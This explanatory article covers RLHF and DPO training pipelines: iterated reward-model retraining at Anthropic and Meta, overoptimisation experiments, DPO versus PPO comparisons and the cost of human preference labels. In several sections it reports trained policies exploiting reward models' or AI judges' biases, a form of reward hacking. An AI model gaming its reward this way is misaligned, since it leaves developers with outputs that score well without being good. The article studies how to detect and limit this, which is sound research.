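*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the first large pipelines to work this way. Crowdworkers talked to a 52-billion-parameter model and chose between two replies at each turn. They first made 44,000 helpfulness comparisons of replies from an assistant with no preference training. Anthropic trained a reward model on these comparisons and used it to pick the best of several samples, usually 16. Crowdworkers then made another 52,000 comparisons using these better replies.

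The last 22,000 comparisons came from PPO-trained policies, which Anthropic replaced roughly once a week for about five weeks. For each update, it mixed the new comparisons with the old ones, trained new reward models on the mixture, and trained new policies against those models.

They did this because the reward model was less reliable among high-scoring replies. Its predictions were well calibrated on ordinary pairs, so when it gave a reply a 73% chance of being preferred, crowdworkers chose that reply about 73% of the time. When both replies scored highly, it picked the one crowdworkers preferred less often. Two good replies are harder to tell apart and tend to have similar scores, and retraining can't change that. But the training data also contained few replies that good, and comparisons of a stronger policy's replies could add more.

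The researchers also tested when optimisation became unreliable. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against one while scoring it with the other. The two scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used to optimise the policy gave the higher score. This test needs no new labels, but it misses errors that the two reward models share, so it probably detects the problem late.

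Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policies trained with weekly updates to those trained on the earlier data alone. The updated policies also had about 20% more data and better training settings, so the researchers ran a fairer test. They trained two policies with identical settings, one using the 44,000 comparisons of the initial assistant's replies and the other using about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three stages. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained using data from all three stages.

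This is the best evidence from a large model that newer comparisons are worth more than the same number of old ones. However, the researchers think their crowdworkers probably improved during the project, so the later labels may also have been more accurate. The test didn't compare weekly updates with, say, one update after five weeks, so it doesn't support a weekly schedule in particular.

Harmlessness training went less well. Crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful of each pair, so their conversations moved towards worse replies and rarely showed what an excellent reply to a harmful request looks like. Some early policies recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. These policies' harmlessness scores were near the top of the range in the labelled data, while their helpfulness scores were still well inside it. More labels from the same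 task would have added few examples near the top of the harmlessness range, where the reward model lacked data. The researchers partly fixed the problem by training on more helpfulness prompts, and planned to ask crowdworkers to choose the best reply instead.

### Meta's rounds

Meta ran a much larger operation for Llama 2-Chat. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta's annotators produced about 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches, writing a prompt for each and choosing between answers from two variants of the model. As the collection grew, Meta retrained its reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and used them to train five successive versions of the chat model. A reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" on a new kind of answer, so Meta gathered comparisons of the latest versions' answers before each new version.

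Through the fourth version, Meta used the reward models only to select the best of several samples for further fine-tuning, and it added PPO after that. At first, Meta trained each version only on samples from the previous one. The third version was better overall but worse at some things, such as writing rhyming poetry. Meta then included the best samples from all earlier versions, which it says largely solved the problem, though it gives no figures. A model can therefore lose abilities if its developer discards old data when adding new data.

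According to Meta's own reward models, its Llama chat model overtook ChatGPT with the third version. The lead was smaller when GPT-4 was used as a more neutral judge, but the final version still won more than 60% of the time. Human evaluators rated the two about equal, with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model winning 36% of comparisons and tying 31.5%. Each version used newer and more labels, and some also changed the training method, so the improvement across versions doesn't show how much retraining the reward model contributed.

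Meta also checked for reward hacking by scoring the versions with a separate reward model trained on public data. Its scores hadn't diverged from those of the main reward models, and Meta suggests the repeated updates may be why. That is plausible, but the main reward models were also trained partly on those public datasets, so the check was not fully independent.

For Llama 3, Meta replaced PPO with DPO but kept retraining a reward model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds, each with the same steps:

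1. Annotators compared answers from two different models produced by the previous round, and sometimes edited the better one.
2. Meta trained a reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, leaving out pairs of similar quality.
3. The latest chat model wrote 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, and the reward model picked the best.
4. Meta fine-tuned the pretrained model on these answers and other examples.
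5. It then trained the result with DPO, mainly on the newest comparisons.

As the models improved, annotators also wrote more complex prompts. Meta used the newest comparisons for DPO because their answers were closer to what the policy being trained would write. DPO trains directly on the answers in its data, so it gains less from answers that a much weaker model wrote. Old comparisons were still useful for training the reward model, which had to score many kinds of answers.

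These schedules date from 2022 to 2024, and developers may use different ones now. Later work also suggests that training on newer answers helps only if they are judged accurately. In *LIONs* (2024), a model trained with DPO on 10,000 existing comparisons and then on 10,000 comparisons of its own answers did about as well as one trained on 100,000 existing comparisons. But in *CroCo* (2026), generating new answers during training made DPO worse. The judge was an outside reward model that stayed fixed as the policy's answers changed. Ordinary DPO rose to about 0.6 above the baseline and stayed there, while the version that kept generating new answers stayed within about 0.2 of the baseline. The paper attributes this to the policy learning to exploit the judge's biases.

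### What four rounds of retraining achieve

None of these developers measured overoptimisation from one round to the next. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) measured it in a small simulation, with a 410-million-parameter policy and a main reward model of 70 million parameters. In each of four rounds, the current policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model chose between them. The researchers then trained a new reward model and ran 6,000 steps of PPO with a very weak KL penalty. They repeated most set-ups eight times with different random seeds.

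A developer who retrains has to make three choices, and Wolf and colleagues tested several options for each.

| Choice in each round | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which comparisons train the reward model? | The latest round's; all rounds' pooled; a sample of all rounds' with a fixed total size | Pooling was best |
| Which reward does PPO maximise? | The latest reward model's; the average or the lowest of all rounds' scores; the score of one model with averaged parameters | Little difference with the small reward models |
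| Where does the policy start? | The original fine-tuned model; the previous round's policy; a blend of the previous round's starting and final policies | The original model was best |

With pooled data and a restart from the original model, the gap between proxy and gold reward shrank in every round. In the first round, gold reward collapsed beyond about 200 nats of KL divergence and became negative, but by the fourth it stayed positive at high divergence. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every set-up.

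The researchers also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, since two reward models can have similar average scores but differ on the highest-scoring answers. The distributions became more similar early in training, then moved apart at high KL divergence. This happened in all four rounds, and fastest in the first.

With pooling, the reward model had trained on four times as many comparisons by the fourth round. The fixed-size sample did only slightly better than the latest round alone, so most of the benefit of pooling probably came from the extra labels rather than the mixture of old and new answers. But reward models trained on just the latest 1,000 comparisons still led to much better policies in the fourth round than in the first. They had no more labels than before, so the improvement must have come from labelling more relevant answers, which agrees with Anthropic's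 equal-sized test.

Wolf and colleagues did not test a reward model trained on 4,000 comparisons of the original model's answers, so a developer with a fixed budget can't tell from their results whether four rounds of 1,000 labels are better than one round of 4,000.

### Why a policy can't always recover

Continuing from the previous round's policy keeps what the policy has already learned, but it worked badly in the simulation. After the policy overoptimised again in the second round, its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. The researchers attribute this to a loss of variety in its answers.

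That makes recovery hard. Suppose a policy has learned a bad habit that appears in 99.9% of its answers. PPO in this experiment sampled 256 answers at a time, so there is a 77% chance that all of them have the habit. PPO then has no better answer to reinforce, however good the reward model is.

New comparisons may not train the reward model to penalize the habit. If the same policy writes both answers in each pair, only about 2 pairs in 1,000 contain one answer with the habit and one without. In nearly all the others, the habit changes both scores by the same amount and cancels out of the Bradley-Terry prediction. If the habit appeared in 90% of answers, about 180 pairs in 1,000 would differ in this way, so an exploit is much easier to correct before it appears in almost every answer.

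Restarting from the original model avoids this problem. The policy begins each round with varied answers and without the habits it learned in earlier rounds, and it trains against a reward model trained on examples of some of those habits. But restarting also discards whatever the policy learned correctly, so it has to relearn this each round and can get only as far as one round of training takes it. Llama 2 and Anthropic's assistant were both trained this way, and their progress carried over between rounds mainly through better data and reward models.

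Blending the previous round's starting and final policies is a compromise. In the simulation, it improved steadily but didn't catch up with restarting in four rounds, and it didn't fix the most badly overoptimised runs. It did much better with a 160-million-parameter reward model, and Wolf and colleagues think with more rounds it might match or overtake restarting.

Large developers also collect answers from more than one model, which gives them a protection that the simulation lacked. Meta took the two answers in each pair from different models, and Anthropic often had several policies in use at once. If only one of the models has a bad habit, many pairs show the contrast directly. *Llama 2* points out that such pairs also let annotators compare the new model with the old one at no extra cost. Recovery may therefore be easier in a well-designed pipeline than Wolf and colleagues' results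 suggest.

### How long to wait between retrainings

The best retraining interval depends on how far the policy moves before the next retraining. In the earlier example, the gold reward peaks at 200 words and the reward model can learn only a straight line. Suppose each retraining gives that line the correct slope at the policy's current length, and the policy then changes its length in proportion to the slope.

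If each round of training is short, the policy's answers might go from 100 words to 150, then 175, then 188, and settle near 200. If each round is four times as long, they go from 100 words to 300. The new reward model then correctly scores shorter answers higher, and the policy goes back to 100. Even with perfect labels in every round, it can keep alternating between these lengths forever without improving, because both have the same gold reward in this example.

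Wolf and colleagues connect retraining to a theory of predictions that change what they predict. In this theory, a reward model is stable if you optimise a policy against it, retrain it on that policy's answers, and get the same reward model back. Repeated retraining is certain to reach a stable reward model if the training loss is well behaved and a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's answers. PPO doesn't generally meet the second condition, so the theory doesn't guarantee that retraining will ever produce a stable reward model.

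The experiments don't show which retraining interval is best, because none of them varied the interval while keeping the number of labels fixed. Christiano and colleagues compared continuing feedback with feedback only at the start, and Ziegler and colleagues compared 19 retrainings with none. Wolf and colleagues always used 6,000 PPO steps per round, with simulated labels and models far smaller than a commercial assistant. A DeepMind team ran two rounds of retraining on an agent in a virtual world and listed the best way to alternate training and data collection as an open question in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022).

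A developer could instead retrain when the reward model's accuracy drops on newly labelled pairs. Meta set aside 1,000 comparisons from each batch for testing. Its helpfulness model was about 63% accurate, and at that level, accuracy on two such test sets has to differ by about 4 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

Even a real drop in accuracy on new comparisons can be misleading, because better models produce pairs that are harder to judge. Anthropic's final reward model had trained on data from all three stages, yet it scored 74% on comparisons of the initial assistant's replies and only 67% on those from the weekly policies. A fairer check is to train a second reward model on the same data, but with some of the new comparisons replacing an equal number of old ones, then test both models on the rest of the new batch. If the second model does clearly better,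 the old labels are out of date. If both do equally badly, the new pairs are probably harder, and retraining on more of them may not help much.

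## Does DPO escape the dependence on a learned reward?

DPO trains no separate reward model, so there is none to retrain as the policy changes. But the policy's implicit reward still comes from a limited number of comparisons, and DPO-trained policies overoptimise much as PPO-trained ones do. Training on newer answers helps, but a person or another model has to judge them.

### What DPO saves

PPO spends much of its time generating answers, because a language model writes them one token at a time. DPO trains on existing answers, and a model can process all the tokens of each one at once. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes DPO as needing less computing, time and engineering effort. DPO needs only two of PPO's four models, the policy and the reference policy. A developer can also compute the reference policy's probabilities for the whole dataset once and store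 them, so that only the policy has to stay in memory.

DPO also has fewer settings to get wrong. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, started from a 34-billion-parameter model that solved 38.6% of introductory programming problems within five attempts. PPO with small batches lowered this to 18.0%. PPO raised it to 44.4% only after the researchers rescaled the advantages, used much larger batches and gradually updated the reference policy toward the trained one.

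### Answers that nobody compared

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers. A is a good summary, B is a poor one and C is gibberish, and the reference policy writes them with probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. An annotator has compared A with B and chosen A, but nobody has judged C. Since A and B are equally probable under the reference policy, the DPO loss is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}\Big).$$

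C doesn't appear in the formula. At $\beta = 0.1$, two very different policies have the same loss:

| | A | B | C | DPO loss | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Good policy | 0.818 | 0.082 | 0.10 | 0.585 | 0.35 nats |
| Bad policy | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.585 | 1.76 nats |

Both trained policies make A ten times as probable as B, and the loss measures only that ratio. The bad policy writes gibberish (C) 89% of the time, and even A, the answer the annotator chose, has become less probable. Its implicit reward is −0.15 for A, −0.38 for B and 0.22 for C, so it ranks the gibberish first. The bad policy is also five times as far from the reference policy as the good one, but DPO never measures that distance on the policy's own answers.

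Training a separate reward model on this comparison would not constrain its score for C either. If the model happened to score C 0.37 points above A, the bad policy would be optimal for PPO too. But PPO samples C during training, so its KL penalty responds as C becomes more common, and a developer can read the samples and have annotators compare them.

Xu and colleagues prove that if a reward model fits the comparisons as well as possible, any policy that is optimal for PPO under that reward model also minimises the DPO loss. They then give an example in which the reference policy never writes one of the possible answers, but a policy that writes it 90% of the time still minimises the DPO loss. PPO can't choose that policy because the KL penalty would be infinite.

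The example depends on that zero probability. A language model gives every answer at least a tiny probability, so each minimiser of the DPO loss is also optimal for some reward function that fits the comparisons equally well. In principle, the two methods therefore allow the same policies, but training tends to find different ones. In a small test with eight prompts and eight answers, DPO raised the probability of one unlabelled answer from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some unlabelled answers, but PPO's KL penalty kept their probabilities low.

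Real language models don't adjust each answer separately, so training on a comparison of two summaries also changes the probabilities of similar ones. This narrows the range of likely outcomes, but the data include very few of the possible summaries. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a single post has about $10^{141}$ possible 30-token summaries, but the whole Reddit dataset has only about 92,000 comparisons.

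Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, who include two of DPO's inventors, tested this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), using a model small enough to track every possible output. The model made three choices in a row with three options each, giving 27 possible sequences. They fine-tuned it on three sequences and then trained it on a single comparison. DPO and two related methods moved substantial probability to a few sequences outside the data. Repeated DPO runs distributed the probability differently, as one would expect if the loss has many solutions.

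The probability of the chosen answers can fall even while the policy is improving. Developers often fine-tune the reference policy on those answers first, so it already produces similar answers about as often as they occur in the data. Any policy that moves away from the reference, even towards better answers, will then make the chosen answers less probable on average. In Rafailov and colleagues' summarisation runs, quality improved at first as these probabilities fell, and declined only after they had fallen further.

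### Overoptimisation without a reward model

In their main experiment, they trained policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit comparisons. They used three losses, each a function of the gap $x$ between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers:

| Method | Loss | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(x)$ | Always rewards a wider gap, though less and less |
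| SLiC | $\max(0,\,1-x)$ | Stops widening the gap at 1 |
| IPO | $(x-1)^2$ | Pulls the gap back if it exceeds 1 |

DPO's loss can keep falling however far apart the two probabilities move, which weakens the restraint that $\beta$ is supposed to provide. IPO was designed to address this, but a fixed gap would not solve the problem with answer C, because the total probability of A and B could still fall.

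The researchers trained each combination of loss and model size at seven values of $\beta$, for one pass through the data. GPT-4 then compared the policies' summaries with the dataset's on 256 held-out posts. For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With weak penalties, most 6.9-billion-parameter runs did best within the first quarter of the data, then got worse as the divergence kept growing.

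A quarter of the data is only about 23,000 comparisons, or 180 updates, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150 of them. The policy hadn't trained on any comparison twice, so the decline can't come from memorising repeated examples. The exact peak is uncertain because the researchers evaluated only a few checkpoints per run and a win rate from 256 posts has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

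The 1-billion-parameter policies moved furthest from the reference, performed worst and began to overoptimise almost immediately. Larger policies did better, and IPO at 6.9 billion parameters showed little or no overoptimisation. The hump is therefore not inevitable, but none of the policies was large by current standards. DPO and SLiC also produced humps with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on Anthropic's dialogue comparisons.

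Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in the square root of the divergence, which they had used for best-of-$n$, fitted about as well. The fit therefore confirms that win rates rise and then fall as divergence grows, but it provides little evidence of the cause. The three-answer argument explains how DPO could go wrong, but the researchers didn't trace the worse summaries to probability moving onto unlabelled answers.

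A developer can't find the peak in win rate by watching the training statistics. Among models of the same size, the loss and the policy's accuracy at ordering the comparisons both had little or no relation to win rate. As with PPO, the developer needs outside judgments of the policy's answers to decide when to stop.

Penalising length changed the balance between win rate and KL divergence, but the policies still overoptimised, possibly more than without the penalty. Length explained more of the implicit reward in the 1-billion-parameter models than in the larger ones, and more under tight KL limits than under loose ones. The researchers suggest that a policy relies more on simple features when it has little capacity or a tight KL limit.

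### Weighting comparisons by the current policy

*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* found a similar early peak with newer models. It trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on Reddit summaries, using a gold reward model to supply the labels and score the results. At a weak KL penalty of $\beta = 0.01$, most methods peaked after 30–40% of the data, including plain DPO, DPO with added fine-tuning on the chosen answers, and DPO with a length penalty. Among the existing methods, the exception was χPO, which adds a second penalty that grows much faster than KL divergence when an answer becomes far more probable than it was under the reference policy.

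The paper attributes the decline to a mismatch in the KL penalty. PPO averages the penalty over the answers the policy currently generates, while DPO's constraint applies only to answers in the dataset. The two are nearly equivalent at the start of training, when the policy's answers still resemble those in the dataset. Later, DPO constrains the policy on answers it rarely generates and leaves the new kinds of answers it does generate mostly unconstrained.

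The proposed remedy is importance sampling, a standard way to estimate an average over one distribution from samples of another. It multiplies each pair's loss by

$$w = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)},$$

with a cap so that a few pairs can't dominate. If both answers have become 3 nats less probable, the weight is $e^{-6}$, or 0.0025, and the pair has almost no further effect. This requires no new answers and very little extra computing.

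In the three-answer example, the comparison has a weight of 0.33 under the good policy and 0.005 under the bad one. Training would therefore slow as the policy drifted towards gibberish, but nothing would reverse the drift, because no label marks C as bad. The paper acknowledges that the weights have no effect on answers outside the dataset and considers this an advantage, because training fades out instead of extrapolating.

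With the weak penalty, the weighted version improved or held steady over two passes through the data, and training settled at about 30 nats. On Anthropic's dialogue data, it beat the dataset's chosen answers in 74.0% of GPT-4's judgments, compared with 71.1% for plain DPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which tests instruction following, it scored 6.33%, between DPO's 5.81% and χPO's 6.85%. The gains over DPO are modest, and they come from a single small model.

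The weighting also leaves a cap to tune, which affected both how far the policy moved and how well it performed. The researchers compared cap values using win rates from the gold model. A developer without a gold model would need human judgments to make the same comparison. Training fades out at a point that depends only on probabilities, so quality may peak at a different point.

Other methods change the KL penalty itself. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) adjusts $\beta$ for each preference pair by estimating whether a slightly weaker or stronger penalty would separate the two answers better. The paper reports better chatbot scores than most DPO variants achieve. But the adjustment uses only the labelled answers, so it doesn't measure whether an unlabelled answer is good.

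### DPO against PPO on the same comparisons

Ivison and colleagues compared PPO and DPO on the same data. They started from a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, used up to about 61,000 comparisons from each of five datasets, and averaged the results over 11 benchmarks. The starting model scored 56.8.

| Source of comparisons | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
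| Anthropic | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO did better than DPO on every dataset, but only by 0.7 points on average. Choosing the best dataset instead of the worst raised DPO's score by 6.3 points. A developer with a limited budget might therefore gain more from better comparisons than from switching to PPO.

The gap between PPO and DPO was larger in some skills than on average. PPO was ahead by 2.9 points in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but 2.5 points behind in truthfulness. PPO-trained models were much more likely to write out their reasoning before answering, which may explain part of the gain in reasoning. PPO can also use a reward model larger than the policy. A 70-billion-parameter reward model raised the score on a set of school mathematics problems from 53.0% to 58.0%, but the overall average rose only from 62.2 to 62.8.

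Xu and colleagues found a wider gap after tuning PPO carefully. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's comparisons. In GPT-4's evaluations, PPO's answers won 42% of the time and DPO's won 30%, and the rest were ties. On competitive programming problems, a fine-tuned 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2%. PPO raised this to 22.4%, while DPO lowered it to zero, and the model wrote meaningless fragments of code.

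In the programming comparison, the two methods also trained on different data. PPO used programs the model had just written, scored by test cases, while DPO used correct and incorrect programs from the dataset. DPO's collapse might come from its loss function, from training on unfamiliar programs, or from both. All these comparisons date from 2024, and the results may differ on newer models and tasks.

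### Fresh answers or a different loss?

PPO and DPO differ in both their loss and their source of answers, so comparing them directly doesn't isolate the effect of either. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) kept the loss fixed and changed only the answers in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They trained 770-million-parameter policies with IPO on four datasets labelled by an 11-billion-parameter gold model.

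The offline version trained directly on those comparisons. The online version first used them to train a proxy preference model, which then labelled new pairs generated by the current policy at each step. Both versions began with the same information from the gold model. Both also overoptimised, but the online policies peaked higher on all four datasets and generally did better at the same KL divergence. They did so with one fixed set of training settings, even though the offline version had the advantage of a search over settings.

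To find the cause, the researchers saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them, and trained a new policy on them offline. It trained on the same answers and labels as the online policy, but on most datasets it did little better than ordinary offline training. A wider range of answers was therefore not enough, and it also mattered that the policy trained on each pair while it was likely to generate such answers itself.

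Offline training on better answers, with both answers in each pair taken from a fully trained online policy, also improved the offline policy only slightly over its starting point. Training worked better when at least one answer in each pair came from the starting model. A developer who buys comparisons of a much stronger model's answers for DPO may therefore get less from them than from comparisons of the current model's own answers.

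How much timing matters depends on the loss. The researchers also tried a simpler loss, fine-tuning on the winner of each pair. Online training still beat offline training on most datasets, but offline training on the shuffled online data now did about as well as online training. With this loss, having the right answers in the data mattered more than their order. Chatbot Arena was an exception throughout, with little or no online advantage under the simpler loss. The gap also narrowed slowly as policies grew to 11 billion parameters, but the experiment can't show whether it would eventually close.

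The offline policies ordered 60–70% of the dataset's pairs correctly, while the online policies were at or slightly below chance but wrote better answers. As in Rafailov and colleagues' runs, a policy's accuracy on the dataset's pairs was a poor predictor of the quality of its answers.

Xu and colleagues provide a rough test of whether the loss still matters when a model trains on its own new answers. On Anthropic's data, an independent reward model gave DPO's answers an average score of 0.611. A version of DPO that trained on its own newly written answers scored 0.678, and PPO scored 0.718. Training on new answers closed about 60% of the gap between standard DPO and PPO. The rest might come from PPO's loss, but PPO also refreshed its answers much more often, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the two effects.

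### Who labels the new pairs?

Iterated DPO uses fresh answers without PPO's training loop. In each round, the current policy writes several answers to each prompt, a judge picks better and worse ones, and DPO trains on the new pairs. The resulting policy becomes the reference policy for the next round. DPO can't label the pairs itself, so the developer needs a judge in every round.

If people judge the pairs, annotation costs grow with the number of rounds. Four rounds of 20,000 pairs require 80,000 new judgments, nearly as many as the whole Reddit dataset. Meta paid for new human comparisons during Llama 3's six rounds. Fully online training would need even more. Tang and colleagues' standard run labelled 32 pairs at each of 4,000 steps, or 128,000 pairs for one small policy on one task.

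A developer can reduce this cost by labelling in batches, since the answers don't have to come from exactly the current policy. When Tang and colleagues shuffled the online data slightly, performance stayed the same, and it dropped substantially only with more shuffling. That supports labelling periodically rather than at every step, but the experiment doesn't show how large the batches can be for a commercial model.

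If a reward model judges the pairs, labels become cheap, but the policy is again optimising a separate learned reward. Tang and colleagues' proxy agreed with the gold model less often as the online policy moved away from the labelled data, the same drift that undermines PPO. In *CroCo*'s runs, fresh answers and a fixed judge made DPO worse, which suggests that this drift can cancel the benefit of newer answers.

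Repeated rounds can also improve one quality but not another. Xu and colleagues used a learned reward model to label four rounds of DPO on a dataset that puts safety before helpfulness. The share of safe answers rose from 86.7% after the first round to 99.9% after the fourth, but helpfulness hardly changed, ending at −2.96. PPO scored 1.69 for helpfulness with almost the same safety rate, so safety alone doesn't explain DPO's low score.

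Developers can avoid training a reward model by prompting a general language model to compare answers, but the policy can learn to exploit this AI judge's biases too. Test cases are harder to exploit where they cover a task well, but even accurate labels don't guarantee that DPO will improve the policy. Xu and colleagues used test cases to label the 34-billion-parameter model's programs for the introductory programming problems. The model's success rate fell from 38.6% to 34.2% with iterated DPO, while PPO with the same tests raised it to 44.4%. When the model had written no correct program, DPO used a solution from the dataset as the chosen answer, so some of its pairs contained code that the policy was unlikely to write.

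## What do labelling and retraining cost in money, time and computing?

Human labels usually cost far more than the computing needed to train a model on them, at least when answers are short, and they take weeks to collect. For 100,000 comparisons, annotators' pay alone is roughly $130,000 for general work and $740,000 for expert work. Discarded labels, the vendor's share and second opinions can make the total several times higher.

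### A cost formula

Suppose a developer wants $N$ usable comparisons in each of $R$ rounds. The total cost is roughly

$$\text{cost} = R\left(\frac{N\,k\,m\,w}{60\,(1-d)\,s} + F\right),$$

where $k$ annotators judge each pair, a judgment takes $m$ minutes, and annotators earn $w$ dollars an hour. The developer throws away a fraction $d$ of the labelled pairs, and a fraction $s$ of the vendor's price reaches the annotators. The last term, $F$, is whatever else a round costs, mainly computing and the salaries of the people who run it.

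Labelling 100,000 comparisons, at an assumed four minutes each, takes about 6,700 hours. Pay for that work comes to $133,000 at $20 an hour and $740,000 at $111 an hour. The lower rate is ordinary for simple tasks, for which Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish article on what doctors and lawyers earn by training AI, gives a range of $12 to $25. The higher rate is the average the article reports from the expert page of Mercor, a company that supplies specialists to AI developers. In November 2026, Mercor gave an average of $90 on its home page, which would reduce the cost of expert labelling to $600,000.

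The price of labelling also includes the vendor's share. Mercor's contractors receive 60–70% of what it bills, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. If annotators receive two thirds of the price and the developer discards a fifth of the pairs, the developer pays 1.875 times what the annotators earn for the usable pairs.

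| Cost of 100,000 usable comparisons, in dollars | At 20 dollars an hour | At 111 dollars an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators' pay, nothing discarded | 133,000 | 740,000 |
| With a fifth of pairs discarded | 167,000 | 925,000 |
| With the vendor's share as well | 250,000 | 1.39 million |
| With three annotators per pair | 750,000 | 4.16 million |
| Four rounds of this size | 3.0 million | 16.7 million |

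For training data, labelling each pair three times is rarely the best use of the money, since single judgments of new pairs usually carry more information. Running several rounds multiplies the labelling bill only if the developer buys a full new set each time. Splitting the same 100,000 comparisons into four rounds of 25,000 leaves the labelling cost unchanged and adds only three more payments of $F$, plus some time to brief annotators again.

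The four minutes per comparison is the least certain number here. OpenTrain AI's *How to scope an RLHF data program*, a vendor's guide, mentions an early OpenAI experiment in which a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human judgments. Because the clips were short, the judgments took less than an hour in total, or under four seconds each. By contrast, Wen and colleagues' evaluators had up to ten minutes to judge one program. At ten minutes each and 111 dollars an hour, the pay for 100,000 comparisons would be 1.85 million dollars.

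At four minutes per comparison and 20 dollars an hour, each comparison costs 1.33 dollars. Digital Divide Data, another vendor, quotes "well under a dollar to several dollars" for general work, so this rough estimate is at least in the right range.

### How many comparisons have developers bought?

Most of the published counts are several years old. The last column assumes that each pair is judged once, in four minutes, at 20 dollars an hour, so it shows the relative size of these projects rather than what anyone paid.

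| Dataset | Year | Size | Pay for one judgment per pair, in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Reddit summaries | 2020 | About 93,000 comparisons | 124,000 |
| InstructGPT | 2022 | Rankings for about 33,000 prompts | See below |
| Anthropic's helpfulness data (Bai and colleagues) | 2022 | About 118,000 comparisons | 157,000 |
| Llama 2 | 2023 | About 1.4 million comparisons | 1.87 million |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 2025 | 40,476 comparisons | 54,000 |

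InstructGPT's 33,000 rankings yield roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs, at 6 to 36 pairs per ranking. If ordering nine answers takes 15 minutes, each of the 36 pairs takes only 25 seconds. But the pairs overlap, because ranking A above B and B above C also ranks A above C. A full ranking of nine answers contains at most 18.5 bits of information, about half as much as 36 separate choices could.

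The HelpSteer3-Preference figure may understate the labelling involved, because a published pair can require several judgments. For its predecessor, HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators made roughly four to seven judgments for every pair that reached training. At the same ratio, HelpSteer3-Preference would have taken 160,000 to 280,000 judgments, more than Anthropic's 118,000, even though it contains a third as many pairs.

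None of these counts describes a current frontier model. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says that as of 2026 no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it. The proportion of human to AI judgments used to train the latest models is also unknown. Llama 2's total of 1.4 million therefore indicates how many human comparisons one large company thought worth buying in 2023, when developers relied on them more.

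### A six-week contract

Lambert gives the example of a smaller contract, worth about $500,000, with data arriving in weekly batches over six weeks. At the table's prices, including discards and the vendor's share, that would buy about 200,000 general comparisons or 36,000 expert ones.

The developer and vendor first agree on instructions, which are long documents full of corner cases. The first batches are mostly for calibration. The developer checks the labels, finds an instruction that annotators interpreted differently than intended, and revises it. Developers discard a larger share of these batches than of later ones. If the first two of six equal batches were unusable, each remaining comparison would cost 50% more.

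By the fourth or fifth week, the new data should visibly improve the model. This requires a pipeline that can take in a batch, retrain, and give annotators the new policy within days. A team doing this for the first time may not manage that, and the contract keeps running in the meantime. Annotators then spend its last and best weeks comparing answers from a model the team has little confidence in. By the time the pipeline works, the team may be training a different model, for which those labels are out of date.

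Buyers often cannot postpone delivery, because vendors plan their workforces weeks or months ahead. Buyers also have to book sought-after fields such as mathematics and coding well in advance. Vendors favour large or famous customers, and Lambert says some vendors have delivered what they promised only after a customer threatened legal or financial action. He thinks developers probably spend millions of dollars on preference data that never reaches a final model, and he regards this as a normal cost of the business. He gives no breakdown to show what fraction of spending this is.

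How long labelling takes matters as much as what it costs. Getting 100,000 comparisons after discarding a fifth of those collected takes annotators about 8,300 hours. A hundred people working 20 hours a week would take just over four weeks. With three judgments per pair, they would take more than twelve weeks, and finishing in six would require around 210 people. The added annotators would need the same calibration as the first ones. Hiring more experts may not be possible. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, told Fast Company that demand from AI developers was three to four times what his company could supply, according to Dagens PS.

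### What annotators earn and data companies take in

Advertised pay varies widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports hourly rates of $400 for a civil rights attorney, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that a dermatologist can make up to $250 an hour, while a video editor took a job that paid up to $45. Dagens PS gives an average of $31 for AI trainers in general, based on salary data that Mercor compiled, and cites workers who say they earned as little as €3.

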